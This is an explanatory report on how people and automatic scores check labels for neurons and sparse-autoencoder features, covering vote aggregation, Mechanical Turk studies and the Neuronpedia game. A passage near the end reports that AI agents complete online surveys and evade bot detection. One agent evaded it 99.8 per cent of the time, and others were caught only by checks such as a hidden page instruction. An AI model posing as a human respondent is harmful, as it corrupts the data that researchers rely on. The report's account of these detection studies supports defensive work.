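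The features can also change from one training run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, and counted the feature as shared if the two were similar enough. For Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. For a much smaller model, 42 per cent were shared. Even after nine runs, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical autoencoder had appeared in no other.

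Shared features had better labels on average, but a good label score doesn't guarantee that a feature will appear in another run. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its label had a detection score of 0.865, but the feature's closest match in the other run responded to something unrelated. Some older types of autoencoder were more consistent. Paulo and Belrose suggest treating a dictionary as one useful way of dividing up a model's activity, rather than as a complete list of the features the model uses. A player's label can still correctly describe a feature in one dictionary.

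### Ranking labels, and playing for points

An imperfect score can still be useful in a game if it ranks better labels above worse ones, and some scores can do this. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures on neurons whose correct labels they already knew, such as those that stand for the categories in an image classifier. On a scale where 1 means that every correct label ranked above every wrong one, the correlation scored 0.88, recall scored 0.67, and the correlation with half of the inputs taken from the top examples scored 0.66.

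The ranking of features also has to hold when the passages change. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 features from each of two models several times, each time with a different random draw of passages. For both simulation and detection, the ten best features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. The average scores were fairly steady, so a researcher who checked only the averages would have missed this. When the passages stayed the same, rewording a label changed its fuzzing score a great deal but its simulation and detection scores only a little.

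Their study ranked different features, while a game would mostly compare several labels for one feature. That is easier because every player can get the same passages. If players got different passages, luck could decide the winner. The game would also need many passages, and players shouldn't see them in advance, or they could write labels that just list what the passages contain.

Players who try to maximise a score will also find whatever it fails to measure, as Foldit players did with strained protein backbones. Under detection scoring, they would learn that a broad label is safer than a precise one. Under fuzzing, they might gain points just by rephrasing a label. A language model trained on the same score to write labels would learn the same tricks and could apply them to millions of features.

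Optimising a label for a score does less harm when the test changes in response to the label. OpenAI raised its simulation scores by having GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples, then revise the label based on how the neuron activated on them. People could do this too, and EleutherAI planned to put its labels on Neuronpedia so that visitors could try to disprove them. In a game, one player could write a label and another could earn points for a sentence that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature. For example, one sentence about a sheepdog that doesn't activate the feature would be enough to challenge the label "dogs".

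Counterexamples can also help to choose between labels. Neuronpedia still uses an adapted version of OpenAI's labelling method, with newer models, and shows two labels for one feature of the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The label from GPT-5-mini is numeric percentages, especially in finance, and the label from GPT-5 is fixed-rate securities and calculations about them. A weather forecast with a 40% chance of rain fits only the first label, so activation on it would favour that label.

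The activation would settle most such contests, but players could still argue about whether a sentence fits a label. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30 per cent of GPT-4's neuron labels. One label covers pizza "and related food items", which might mean all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Several people would have to agree on what the label meant before the game could award points.

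## How can many unreliable answers be combined into a reliable one?

Taking the majority answer from several people works well when they make mistakes independently and the thing they are looking for is fairly common. Neither condition is guaranteed when people check feature labels. They often make the same mistakes, especially if several of them have asked the same chatbot, and the concept in a label may appear in only one passage in a hundred, or fewer.

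### Majority votes and rare concepts

Suppose researchers want to check the label "lizards" for a neuron in an image model, so they ask people which images contain a lizard. Assume each rater gives the wrong answer 13 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a lizard, and that raters err independently. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports roughly this error rate among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

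If three raters vote, the majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.87³ + 3 × 0.87² × 0.13 = 0.954

So three raters are right 95.4 per cent of the time, and five would be right 98.2 per cent of the time. But if lizards are rare, even a small error rate produces more false lizards than real ones. The table shows what to expect from 10,000 images, of which 100 contain a lizard:

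| An image counts as a lizard if | Lizards found | False lizards | Share of "yes" verdicts that are right | Correlation for a perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, working alone, says yes | 87 | 1,287 | 6% | 0.21 |
| At least two of three say yes | 95 | 458 | 17% | 0.39 |
| All three say yes | 66 | 22 | 75% | 0.70 |

The last column assumes that the neuron is active on exactly the 100 lizard images, so the label should score 1. Raters' mistakes alone lower the score to 0.39 under a majority vote. Requiring all three raters to agree helps, but a quarter of the "yes" verdicts are still wrong and a third of the lizard images are missed.

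The effect of each answer is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. Before anyone has looked at an image, the odds that it contains a lizard are 1 to 99. Each yes multiplies the odds by 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same number. Two yeses and a no leave the odds at 6.7 to 99, a probability of 6 per cent. If all three answers are yes, the probability is 75 per cent, and a fourth yes raises it to 95 per cent.

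### Test questions

Real raters differ in skill and care. To find the unreliable ones, researchers often mix in questions whose answers they already know. They then drop people who get too many wrong, or give less weight to those people's answers. Eyewire similarly weighted its players by comparing their work with cells that experts had corrected.

The test questions need to include plenty of lizards. On a random set of images, a rater who answers no every time without looking is right 99 per cent of the time and scores higher than an honest rater with 87 per cent accuracy. The test also needs a lot of questions, because a rater who gets 87 out of 100 right could easily have a true accuracy between 80 and 94 per cent.

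Test questions about lizards are easy to make because large collections of images already come with the names of the animals in them. Most feature labels have no such collection. For a label like "fixed-rate securities and calculations about them", a researcher has to sort passages by hand to make the questions, and a rater who passes that test may still do badly on the next label.

### Estimating skill without an answer key

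Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their problem came from medicine, where several doctors may record different things about the same patient. The method goes back and forth between two unknowns:

1. Guess the true answers, for example by majority vote.
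2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each rater says yes when the answer is yes and how often when it is no.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example in which the method overrules a majority. Put as a yes-or-no question, the right answer is yes for 20 per cent of items. Three raters behave as follows:

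| Rater | Says yes when the answer is yes | Says yes when the answer is no | Answer on this item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| B | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| C | 90% | 20% | No |

To compare the two possibilities, multiply how common each one is by the chance that the raters would then have answered as they did:

yes: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

no: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

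The probability of yes is 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11 per cent, even though two of the three raters said yes. It is low because C, who said no, is the most accurate rater, and because yes was unlikely to begin with.

The method also works when some people aren't trying. Someone who says yes 90 per cent of the time, whatever the truth, multiplies both lines by the same number, so their answer cancels out. A rater with a consistent bias is still useful, because the calculation allows for the bias. Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on crowdworkers who chose which dictionary sense a word had in a sentence, with up to 25 people per sentence. They could identify the sense with high confidence for most sentences, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach.

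A plain majority vote can still be better than Dawid and Skene's method. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares them in two examples. When a few experts work among many spammers, the spammers win the vote, while Dawid and Skene's method identifies the experts. But the method does worse than voting when some people are experts on only one type of item, because it also gives extra weight to their answers on items they know nothing about. This could easily happen with a crowd checking feature labels, which cover law, biology, programming and many other subjects.

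### Checking 1,000 labels on Mechanical Turk

Oikarinen and colleagues used crowdworkers to compare five automatic methods for labelling neurons in image models. They scored five labels for each of 200 neurons. A label's score was the correlation, across a standard set of 50,000 images, between the neuron's activation and the presence of the concept it named. Each answer cost $0.004, so having three people look at every image would cost $600 per label.

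A random sample of images is cheaper but wasteful. If a concept appears in 1 per cent of images, a random sample of 90 will contain no example of it 40 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, in which they picked informative images more often and then corrected for having done so. The ideal chance of picking an image x is

q(x) ∝ |a(x) × c(x)|

where a is the neuron's activation and c is the presence of the concept, both measured relative to their averages. This mostly favours images that contain the concept and strongly activate the neuron. Nobody knows c before the raters have answered, so the researchers used a guess from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well a phrase matches an image.

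To illustrate the correction, suppose SigLIP marks 1,000 of the 50,000 images as likely lizards, and the researchers sample 90 of these and 90 of the rest. Each marked image is 25 times as likely to be picked as in a random sample of 180, so it counts for one twenty-fifth as much. If the raters find 45 lizards among the marked images and none among the others, the estimated share of lizards is 45 ÷ 25 ÷ 180, or 1 per cent. In the 2025 tests, importance sampling needed about one-thirtieth as many answers as random sampling for the same accuracy.

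The researchers saved another factor of about 5 by starting the odds calculation above from SigLIP's guess for each image, instead of from 1 to 99 for all of them. If SigLIP gives an image an even chance of containing a lizard, two yeses and a no raise the probability to 87 per cent. If SigLIP puts the chance at 0.1 per cent, the lowest value the researchers allowed, two yeses alone raise it only to about 4 per cent. The 2025 study used two raters per image, so in such a case their answers couldn't outweigh SigLIP's guess.

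Almost all of this fivefold saving came from SigLIP. When the researchers gave every image the same starting odds, the Bayesian calculation did about as well as a majority vote.

Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720, or $0.72 per label. But the researchers revised these figures for the version they published at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. *Beyond Top Activations* is based on a larger test and its numbers are less flattering:

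| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the test of raters' accuracy | 5 | 10 |
| Raters' error rate | 13% | 23% |
| Saving from importance sampling | about 30 times | about 13 times |
| Saving from Bayesian aggregation | about 5 times | about 3 times |
| Answers per label | 90 images × 2 raters | 180 images × 3 raters |
| Cost per label | $0.72 | $2.16 |
| Cost of the study | $720 | $2,160 |
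| Estimated cost without the two methods | $108,000 | about $90,000 |

At the higher error rate, where each rater is wrong 23 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three is right 86.6 per cent of the time. If a concept appears in 1 per cent of images, only 6 per cent of majority "yes" verdicts are correct. When all three raters say "yes", they are correct 27 per cent of the time. Checking a label costs $2.16, so checking one for every feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary that Templeton and colleagues built would cost about $73 million.

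According to the study's supplement, the researchers accepted only experienced workers in the United States, with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98 per cent, and paid them roughly $12 an hour. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The workers scored 0.40 in the accuracy test, while three of the researchers scored 0.77 on the same neurons. In the main study, the workers scored only 0.19 and 0.27 on the two image models. This was partly because of some of the labels, since one labelling method sometimes returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which doesn't describe anything a worker could look for in a picture.

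### How much the image model contributed

SigLIP could also have done the checking by itself. In the supplement, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human answers per label collected without its help. The main study collected 540 answers per label, so the raters alone would have been less accurate than SigLIP alone. Combining them was more accurate than either, and SigLIP alone had about 15 per cent more error than the combination. Raters without SigLIP's guesses were the most accurate option only with more than about 1,000 answers per label, which would cost over $4.

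Importance sampling also helped most with the concepts that SigLIP already recognised well. For the half of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP could recognise almost perfectly, it reduced the error to about a seventh of what random sampling gave. It made almost no difference for the tenth of the neurons whose concepts SigLIP could hardly recognise at all, although people's judgement would be most valuable for those concepts.

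The researchers' comparison of the five labelling methods tells a similar story. These are the average correlations over the two image models:

| Labelling method | SigLIP alone | Raters and SigLIP | Raters' answers, equal starting odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.269 | 0.213 | 0.114 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.188 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| INVERT | 0.161 | 0.132 | 0.081 |
| MAIA | 0.145 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
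| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.129 | 0.104 | 0.085 |

The order is identical in the first two columns, and the top two methods keep their places in the third, so the crowd wasn't needed just to identify the best method. However, the agreement is partly a result of the setup. SigLIP chose the images that the raters saw, and its guesses influenced the middle column. This version of Linear Explanations, the winning method, also uses SigLIP's guesses to decide which concept fits a neuron. When SigLIP's guesses are left out of the final count, the lead of Linear Explanations over CLIP-Dissect is not statistically significant.

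MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models to write more elaborate labels, did no better than the simpler methods. Oikarinen and colleagues think this is mainly because both focus on the images that activate a neuron most, and so write labels that are too specific. They also warn that lay raters may favour simple labels over complex ones that require expert knowledge. Such a preference probably doesn't fully explain the result, because SigLIP alone also ranked the two methods low.

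### Errors that everyone makes

All these calculations assume that raters err independently. Suppose that 10 per cent of the images fool every rater, for example because they show a newt that looks like a lizard. Raters also make occasional independent slips on the other images, which bring each rater's total error rate to 13 per cent, as before. A majority vote of three raters is then wrong 10.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.6 per cent if all their errors were independent. A vote of a hundred raters would still be wrong 10 per cent of the time, because more votes remove only the slips.

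Agreement can't reveal shared mistakes either, as with Eyewire's novices. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same difficult ones, so they agreed more often than their accuracy justified. Dawid and Skene's method can even make things worse, because it weights raters by how well they match the estimated answers. If most raters can't tell a newt from a lizard, one who can will look unreliable and get less weight.

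The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* reports that giving each image its own error rate, to allow for difficult images, produced slightly worse results than using one rate for all. The researchers suspect that even nine answers per image are too few to show which images are difficult. To find a shared mistake, a project needs information from outside the vote, such as an expert's opinion or test questions about newts.

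### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Workers who use the same language model can all make the same mistake. Crowdworkers are paid by the task, so they have a reason to use one. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West repeated an older summarising task on Mechanical Turk and looked for signs of language models in the workers' keystrokes and text. They estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of the workers had used one, months after ChatGPT came out.

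Later that year, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, found that countermeasures significantly reduced workers' use of language models but did not end it. Answers written with a model were good but similar to one another. Using a model may therefore improve a single answer, but it makes a vote less reliable, because three workers who consult the same model provide little more evidence than one.

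People still use language models for this kind of work. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of participants on a large platform said they used them to answer open-ended questions. Writing a feature label is also an open-ended task. Workers have less reason to use a chatbot when ticking the images that show a lizard, because the task is so quick that copying the images across would hardly save time.

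AI agents remove even that obstacle, since they can open a study in a browser and complete it without a person. In November 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood demonstrated an agent that evaded detection 99.8 per cent of the time, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Studies of actual platforms have been more reassuring. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that found very little evidence of agents on nearly all the platforms researchers use. The exception was Mechanical Turk, where chatbots apparently produced about 16 per cent of the data. Another 2026 study, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, also found large differences among seven platforms.

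If 16 per cent of raters were agents running the same model, about 7 per cent of images would have at least two agents among their three raters, and the agents could outvote the person. Nobody has shown that this happened in the neuron study, which screened its workers and asked them to click on images, but the study did use the platform with the worst record.

Low pay and the trouble of setting up an agent may have kept the numbers down elsewhere, and both obstacles are shrinking. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents complete the same survey 40 times each. Human participants had received £0.75 (about $1) for it. Three agents ran on free models on the researchers' own computer, so their only running cost was electricity. Five cost between $0.04 and $0.60 per survey, and only the ninth, at $1.81, cost more than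 the payment.

Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check caught them all. Cloudflare, a widely used bot-detection service, caught none. An instruction hidden in the page always caught the three free agents and the two that combined a commercial model with free software. Google's reCAPTCHA always caught two of the remaining four, and a record of attempts to paste text always caught the other two. Together, these three checks would have caught every agent on every run. However, Rilla and colleagues had not adapted the agents to avoid the checks, which a determined cheat would do.

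Written answers were the best way to tell agents from people, and the free agents' text was the least like human text. This helps a project that asks people to write labels, but not one that asks them to check labels, because a yes or no has no text to analyse.

On some platforms, bad answers come mainly from careless people rather than agents. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik estimates that 5 to 10 per cent of online data is junk, depending on the platform. Careless people tend to make different mistakes from one another, which voting and weighting can correct. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to remove. They may also match those of the language model that wrote the labels, and the check would then miss the errors it was meant to find. Unpaid volunteers have less reason to let an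 agent answer for them, though a leaderboard might tempt a few.

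## What happened when people were recruited to label neurons and features?

Getting people to write labels was easy. Workers on Mechanical Turk described 20,000 neurons for about $4,800, and players of a free game called Neuronpedia wrote more than 10,000 labels in well under a year. Telling which labels were good was much harder. Several of the researchers who collected people's answers wanted them mainly to build a program that would do the job instead.

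### The Neuronpedia game

Neuronpedia, a website that now hosts millions of feature pages, began as a game. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, launched it in the summer of 2023 after three weeks of work. He wanted it to become "the Wikipedia for neurons".

Players saw one GPT-2 neuron at a time, along with the passages that activated it most strongly. They could vote for an existing label, write a new one or skip the neuron. GPT-4 had written the first labels, and the site gave each new label a simulation score.

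The game started with layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 model, and Neuronpedia still shows both human and machine labels for some of those neurons. For neuron 1486, a user wrote "phrases about video game playing, especially about starting at a Nth level". GPT-4 Turbo's label is about numbers in the context of levels, counts and measurements. Typing in a recipe that calls for three cups of flour would help decide between the two labels, because it fits only the second.

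Lin imagined millions of people solving neurons every day, as they do crosswords. AI companies would post new models for players to work through, and thousands of players would become interested enough in AI safety to contribute in other ways. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (2025), he recalls that he also wanted to use the labels to train language models to explain neurons accurately.

He also published a list of ten ways the game could fail. People might not care about AI safety, or might find the game dull. Neurons might be the wrong thing to label. Even the best human labels might be poor, and the score might be bad and impossible to improve. The other risks were bugs, lack of money, legal threats from AI companies, spam and abusive users, and the project being too slow to matter.

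Money was a problem from the start. Scoring one label cost about $0.24, which Lin paid himself, so he limited players to three new labels a day, then soon raised the limit to ten. One player reached the limit just as they were getting into the game. At that price, scoring one label for each of the 307,200 neurons that OpenAI had labelled would have cost about $74,000. Players offered to continue without scores, and one suggested scoring only the labels that other players had voted for. Lin liked the suggestion, but most labels had few or no votes.

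Comments on *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, a page on the project-funding site Manifund, show that donors were unsure what the labels were for. Austin Chen gave $2,500, about enough to score 10,000 labels, mainly because the website was so well made. Chen didn't know whether the game was fun enough to spread by itself, and was even less sure that it would help with AI safety. Anton Makiievskyi asked to buy a subscription to play more, but couldn't see the use of naming neurons and asked why the network couldn't write the explanations itself. Lin replied that GPT-4 already did this, but its explanations weren't great, so people were needed.

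### Neurons with several meanings, and a score that players distrusted

Many players complained about neurons that had no single meaning. "This neuron is a polysemantic mess," one wrote in the comments on Neuronpedia, and others were stumped. One player wanted a way to label a neuron that responded both to the letter c in the middle of a word and to the names of towns near Berlin. Lin suggested joining the two meanings with "or", but he saw that this would become unwieldy for a neuron with four or five meanings, and that players could then submit the same list in a different order.

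An interpretability researcher proposed a button for marking a neuron as a mess. This would have been useful because the skip button didn't distinguish players who thought a neuron had no clear meaning from those who were bored. Lin also gave players a point for skipping so that nobody would vote for a bad label just to score, but one player said this made the points feel meaningless.

Some players got better with practice. One advised the others to look for particular words and phrases, because the suggested labels tended to name vague topics while the neurons responded to something much narrower. Another thought that most neurons responded to grammar or parts of words.

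This kind of care didn't always earn a high score. Players complained that correct labels ranked very low, below wrong ones from GPT. Lin agreed that the score often ignored context. If a neuron's strongest examples were "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label would be "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. This is the guide-dog problem again. The test probably contained few cats without a colour, so the broader label wasn't marked down.

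By its public release later in 2023, the game had pixel art, levels, potions and a leaderboard. Players wrote labels in Explain Mode and checked existing ones in Dig Mode, which earned them "bones" to spend on items such as hats for their character's pet. Lin hoped that these checks would eventually replace the automatic score, but he hadn't yet had time to connect the two modes. Relying on other players' checks would also mean that players couldn't see immediately how well they had done.

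Players seem to have preferred writing labels to judging them. During the test period they wrote more than 3,000 labels but cast only about 500 votes, or one for every six labels, which is far too few to rank labels by popularity. However, they made over 2,000 checks in Dig Mode, which rewarded them for checking.

Lin thought the hardest part of the design was making the game both fun and useful. Winning at Wordle feels fair because each puzzle has a definite solution, but a neuron often has no right answer, and a player who finds a good explanation may still get a bad score. The clues also caused trouble because they came partly from text scraped off the web. After one player complained about erotica, Lin looked for a way to skip neurons with explicit passages, but nearly all neurons had some, so he let players hide individual passages instead.

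### Did the players beat GPT-4?

Half of the 10,000 or so labels that players submitted scored higher than GPT-4's, according to Lin. (In an early 2024 update on Manifund, he put the total at about 20,000, which may include GPT-4's labels.) This is about what we'd expect if players and GPT-4 were equally good, but the comparison wasn't blind, and the players had several advantages.

Players could see the existing labels before writing their own. The standard view didn't show who had written each label, but players found out after submitting whether they had beaten the highest score. An advanced view also showed each label's author and score. Some players used this information. In the comments on Neuronpedia, one apologised for "spamming answers" while testing whether different wordings would score better than GPT's label. Another resubmitted because the site didn't show that their first label,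 which was slightly better, had beaten GPT's.

Players also chose when to compete. Anyone who liked GPT-4's label could vote for it and move on, so players probably wrote new labels mostly where GPT-4 had done badly. Suppose GPT-4 had labelled 40 of 100 neurons well, and players wrote labels only for the other 60 and won half of those contests. Half of the players' labels would then beat GPT-4's, but players would have improved the labels of only 30 of the 100 neurons. GPT-4's labels were also easy to beat, since most of the labels OpenAI published had scored poorly. The game rejected only exact duplicates, so if "banana" had beaten GPT-4, another player could submit "bananas" and add a second win.

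On the other hand, players seem to have missed some wins they deserved because of the scoring, as with the coloured cats. So the result doesn't show which side wrote better labels. A fair test would pick neurons at random, show people the passages without any label, allow one attempt each, and score both sides on new passages.

### Why the game closed

In early 2024 Lin closed the game and turned Neuronpedia into a set of tools for researchers, some of which he had demonstrated in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions* (January 2024). Lin writes that the game had been interesting but served only one part of one research question, and that he wanted to help more researchers with a wider range of work.

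Lin closed the game because he thought that even a better version would not be the most useful thing to build, a reason that wasn't on his list of ten. Several of the listed problems did occur, including the shortage of money, the trouble with neurons and the weak score, but he could have kept working on them. He had already added about 3,000 features from sparse autoencoders, which were less likely than neurons to have multiple meanings, though about 800 were only weakly active.

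The growth in the number of features supports his decision. Around the time of the change, the researcher Joseph Bloom's sparse autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 model added about 295,000 feature pages to the site, roughly 30 times the number of labels players had written. By March 2025 the site held more than 50 million labels, most of them written by machines. The players' 10,000 labels would have made up about 0.02 per cent of that total.

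It is hard to say whether the game would have kept its players, because it ran for only about half a year and Lin was redesigning it for much of that time. Chen later called the $2,500 one of the most prescient grants they had made, but Chen was referring to what Neuronpedia became after the game ended.

### Paying people to describe neurons

A larger set of human-written labels already existed when Neuronpedia opened. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) describes how researchers at MIT and elsewhere collected it to train MILAN, a program that labels neurons in image models. They showed Mechanical Turk workers the 15 images that most activated each of about 20,000 neurons from seven models, with the relevant regions highlighted. The workers had to summarise everything in those regions in one sentence. The researchers told them that the regions might all show the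 same thing or might show different things, which allowed for neurons with several meanings.

Three workers described each neuron, producing 60,000 descriptions. Workers had to pass a short test on two neurons first. They spent about 30 seconds on each description and earned $0.08 for it, so the whole set took around 500 hours and cost $4,800 in wages. The three descriptions of each neuron cost $0.24, the same amount Lin later paid to have a language model score a single label.

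Workers often described the same neuron in ways that had little in common. Three workers described one neuron as "whiskers of animals and flowers", "items with many thin lines in a row" and "lines radiating out from a common nucleus". All three could be right, but a majority vote can't combine answers like these, so anyone who wants a single label has to choose one or write a fourth.

The researchers measured agreement with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. They also trained MILAN on six of the models and compared its labels for the seventh with the workers' descriptions:

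| Model and its training images | Agreement among workers | Agreement between MILAN and workers |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | 0.17 | 0.31 |

MILAN's labels matched the workers' labels better than the workers' matched one another, although the two columns may not be strictly comparable. MILAN learned to predict what people typically write, and a typical phrase tends to resemble most people's answers, so the closer match doesn't make its labels more accurate. In the researchers' tests, its labels averaged 2.7 words, compared with 4.5 for the workers', and it used about 1,000 different words, compared with the workers' 4,600.

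MILAN has a way of avoiding labels that are too bland. For a set of images E, it looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d)

The first term measures how likely a person is to write d about these images, and the second how likely a person is to write it about any neuron at all. Suppose 10 per cent of people would write "objects" for these images and 10 per cent for any neuron, while 8 per cent would write "splashes of water" for these images but only 0.01 per cent for any neuron. With natural logarithms, "objects" scores −2.30 + 0.46 = −1.84, and "splashes of water" scores −2.53 + 1.84 = −0.69. The more specific label scores higher, though people would write it slightly less often for these images.

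MILAN still made mistakes that a person wouldn't. It labeled one neuron "Noodle dishes" when a worker had described what the neuron responded to as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects". It also had trouble with concepts missing from its training data, and *CoSy* (2024) identifies the need for such a dataset as the method's main limit. A new kind of image might require a new round of paid descriptions.

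The labels were good enough to be useful, though. The researchers used them to examine twelve image models trained on images in which all the faces had been blurred for privacy. They narrowed the search by looking for words such as "face" and "nose" in MILAN's labels, then checked the matching neurons themselves, knowing what they were looking for. They found 142 neurons that responded to human faces, compared with 213 in models trained on ordinary images. Some appeared to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces. Blurring had not stopped the models from learning about faces.

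### Asking whether a feature belongs

Some studies avoided the problem of wording by asking people to choose an answer instead of writing one. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) wanted to know when an image classifier relies on "spurious" features, which only tend to appear with an object, such as the fingers in pictures of plasters. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object.

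The researchers picked 232 kinds of object and the five neurons that contributed most to recognising each, which gave 1,160 pairs. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each pair and decided whether the neuron was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background. They saw the five images that activated the neuron most strongly, heatmaps of the regions that mattered, and versions in which a program had exaggerated whatever the neuron responded to. In one case the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the exaggerated image showed that the neuron responded to the wires.

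By majority vote, workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious. Singla and Feizi then tested a standard classifier, ResNet-50, which recognised 95.4 per cent of drakes (male ducks). Its accuracy fell by at least 41.5 points when they added visual noise to spurious regions such as the water, but by at most 4.6 points when they added it to core regions such as the bird's head. The classifier was recognising drakes largely by their surroundings, which its accuracy score did not reveal.

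The researchers later covered all 1,000 kinds of object in ImageNet, the standard image collection. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) reports 468 more spurious pairs among another 3,840. According to *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), 137 workers did an average of 140 tasks each and were paid $0.10 a task, or about $8 an hour. That comes to roughly $1,900 in total, or about $4 for every spurious pair found.

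This is the most successful use of crowdworkers on the insides of a neural network so far. Workers needed only common sense to answer the question, and their answers exposed a weakness that ordinary testing had missed. In a second study, workers confirmed that the heatmaps highlighted the same thing in strongly and weakly activating images for 152 of the first 160 spurious pairs, and for 87 per cent of all 630. This checks whether the neuron is consistent, but not whether the workers were right to call it spurious. The method may also miss signals that a heatmap can't show, such as a person's gender.

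In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier based on a language model to tell professors from nurses, using examples in which gender always predicted profession. A person then went through the features in the classifier's circuit and removed those they judged irrelevant to the task. On balanced examples, accuracy rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent overall, and from 24.4 to 76 per cent for the group the classifier had handled worst. Human judgement took the place of the usual remedy, which is to collect examples in which gender and profession don't go together.

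### Testing whether people understand a neuron

A worker can describe the images that most strongly activate a neuron without understanding how it responds to other images. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this understanding directly instead of asking for labels. Mechanical Turk workers saw nine images that strongly activated a unit (a neuron or a group of similar ones) and nine that activated it weakly. They then picked which of two new images would activate the unit more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

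The study covered 767 units in nine image models, with 30 people for each unit. Workers were right about 80 per cent of the time, and they did no better on any other model than on GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), which was almost ten years old. Larger models and more training data hadn't made individual units easier to understand.

The 80 per cent accuracy came from an easy version of the test, in which the two new images were also among the most extreme in the collection. When Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models using slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activity, accuracy dropped sharply. It fell almost to chance when the examples were artificial images. Units that people understood well in the easy test were not especially likely to be understood well in the harder one. So people had learned what the most extreme images looked like,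 but little about the rest of the unit's behaviour.

The task is difficult partly because natural images show many things at once. If a unit responds to feathers, the images that activate it most strongly will be full of birds, so the viewer can't tell whether it responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky. Researchers create artificial images to isolate the cause, but workers did worse with these than with natural images in every model tested.

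The study also shows that even a careful project may have to discard much of its crowd data. The researchers hired only people with at least 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 99 per cent or more, and aimed to pay them $15 an hour. They still discarded 57,310 of the 133,310 answers. They rejected about 10,600 of these only because the worker had taken part before. The rest, 35 per cent of all answers, came from sessions that failed a check, for example because the worker got obvious questions wrong or finished too quickly.

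The researchers estimate that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost around $25,000, or about $3.60 a unit. That is 15 times the price of three descriptions of a neuron for MILAN. Even at that price, 30 answers give only a rough measurement. A unit that people would get right 80 per cent of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 66 to 94 per cent in one such test.

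Zimmermann and colleagues considered it infeasible to test entire models this way, so they released their data to help others build automatic measures. They tried two simple ideas themselves, that units are easier to understand if they respond to a small part of the image or to few images, but neither worked. Later in 2023, *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* proposed an automatic index of interpretability and replaced the human participants in this kind of test with a computer simulation.

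### Rating the features of sparse autoencoders

When researchers began to use sparse autoencoders on language models, they needed evidence that features were easier to understand than neurons. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate the interpretability of features and neurons from Pythia-70M, a small language model. The workers rated the features significantly higher. They also gave higher ratings to features from a circuit the researchers had found than to features picked at random.

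A rating like this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction, because people can see meaningless patterns, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did. A worker may give a high rating to a clear pattern that breaks down on other text. But this would affect ratings of both neurons and features, so the ratings are better evidence of a difference between the two than of how well anyone understands either.

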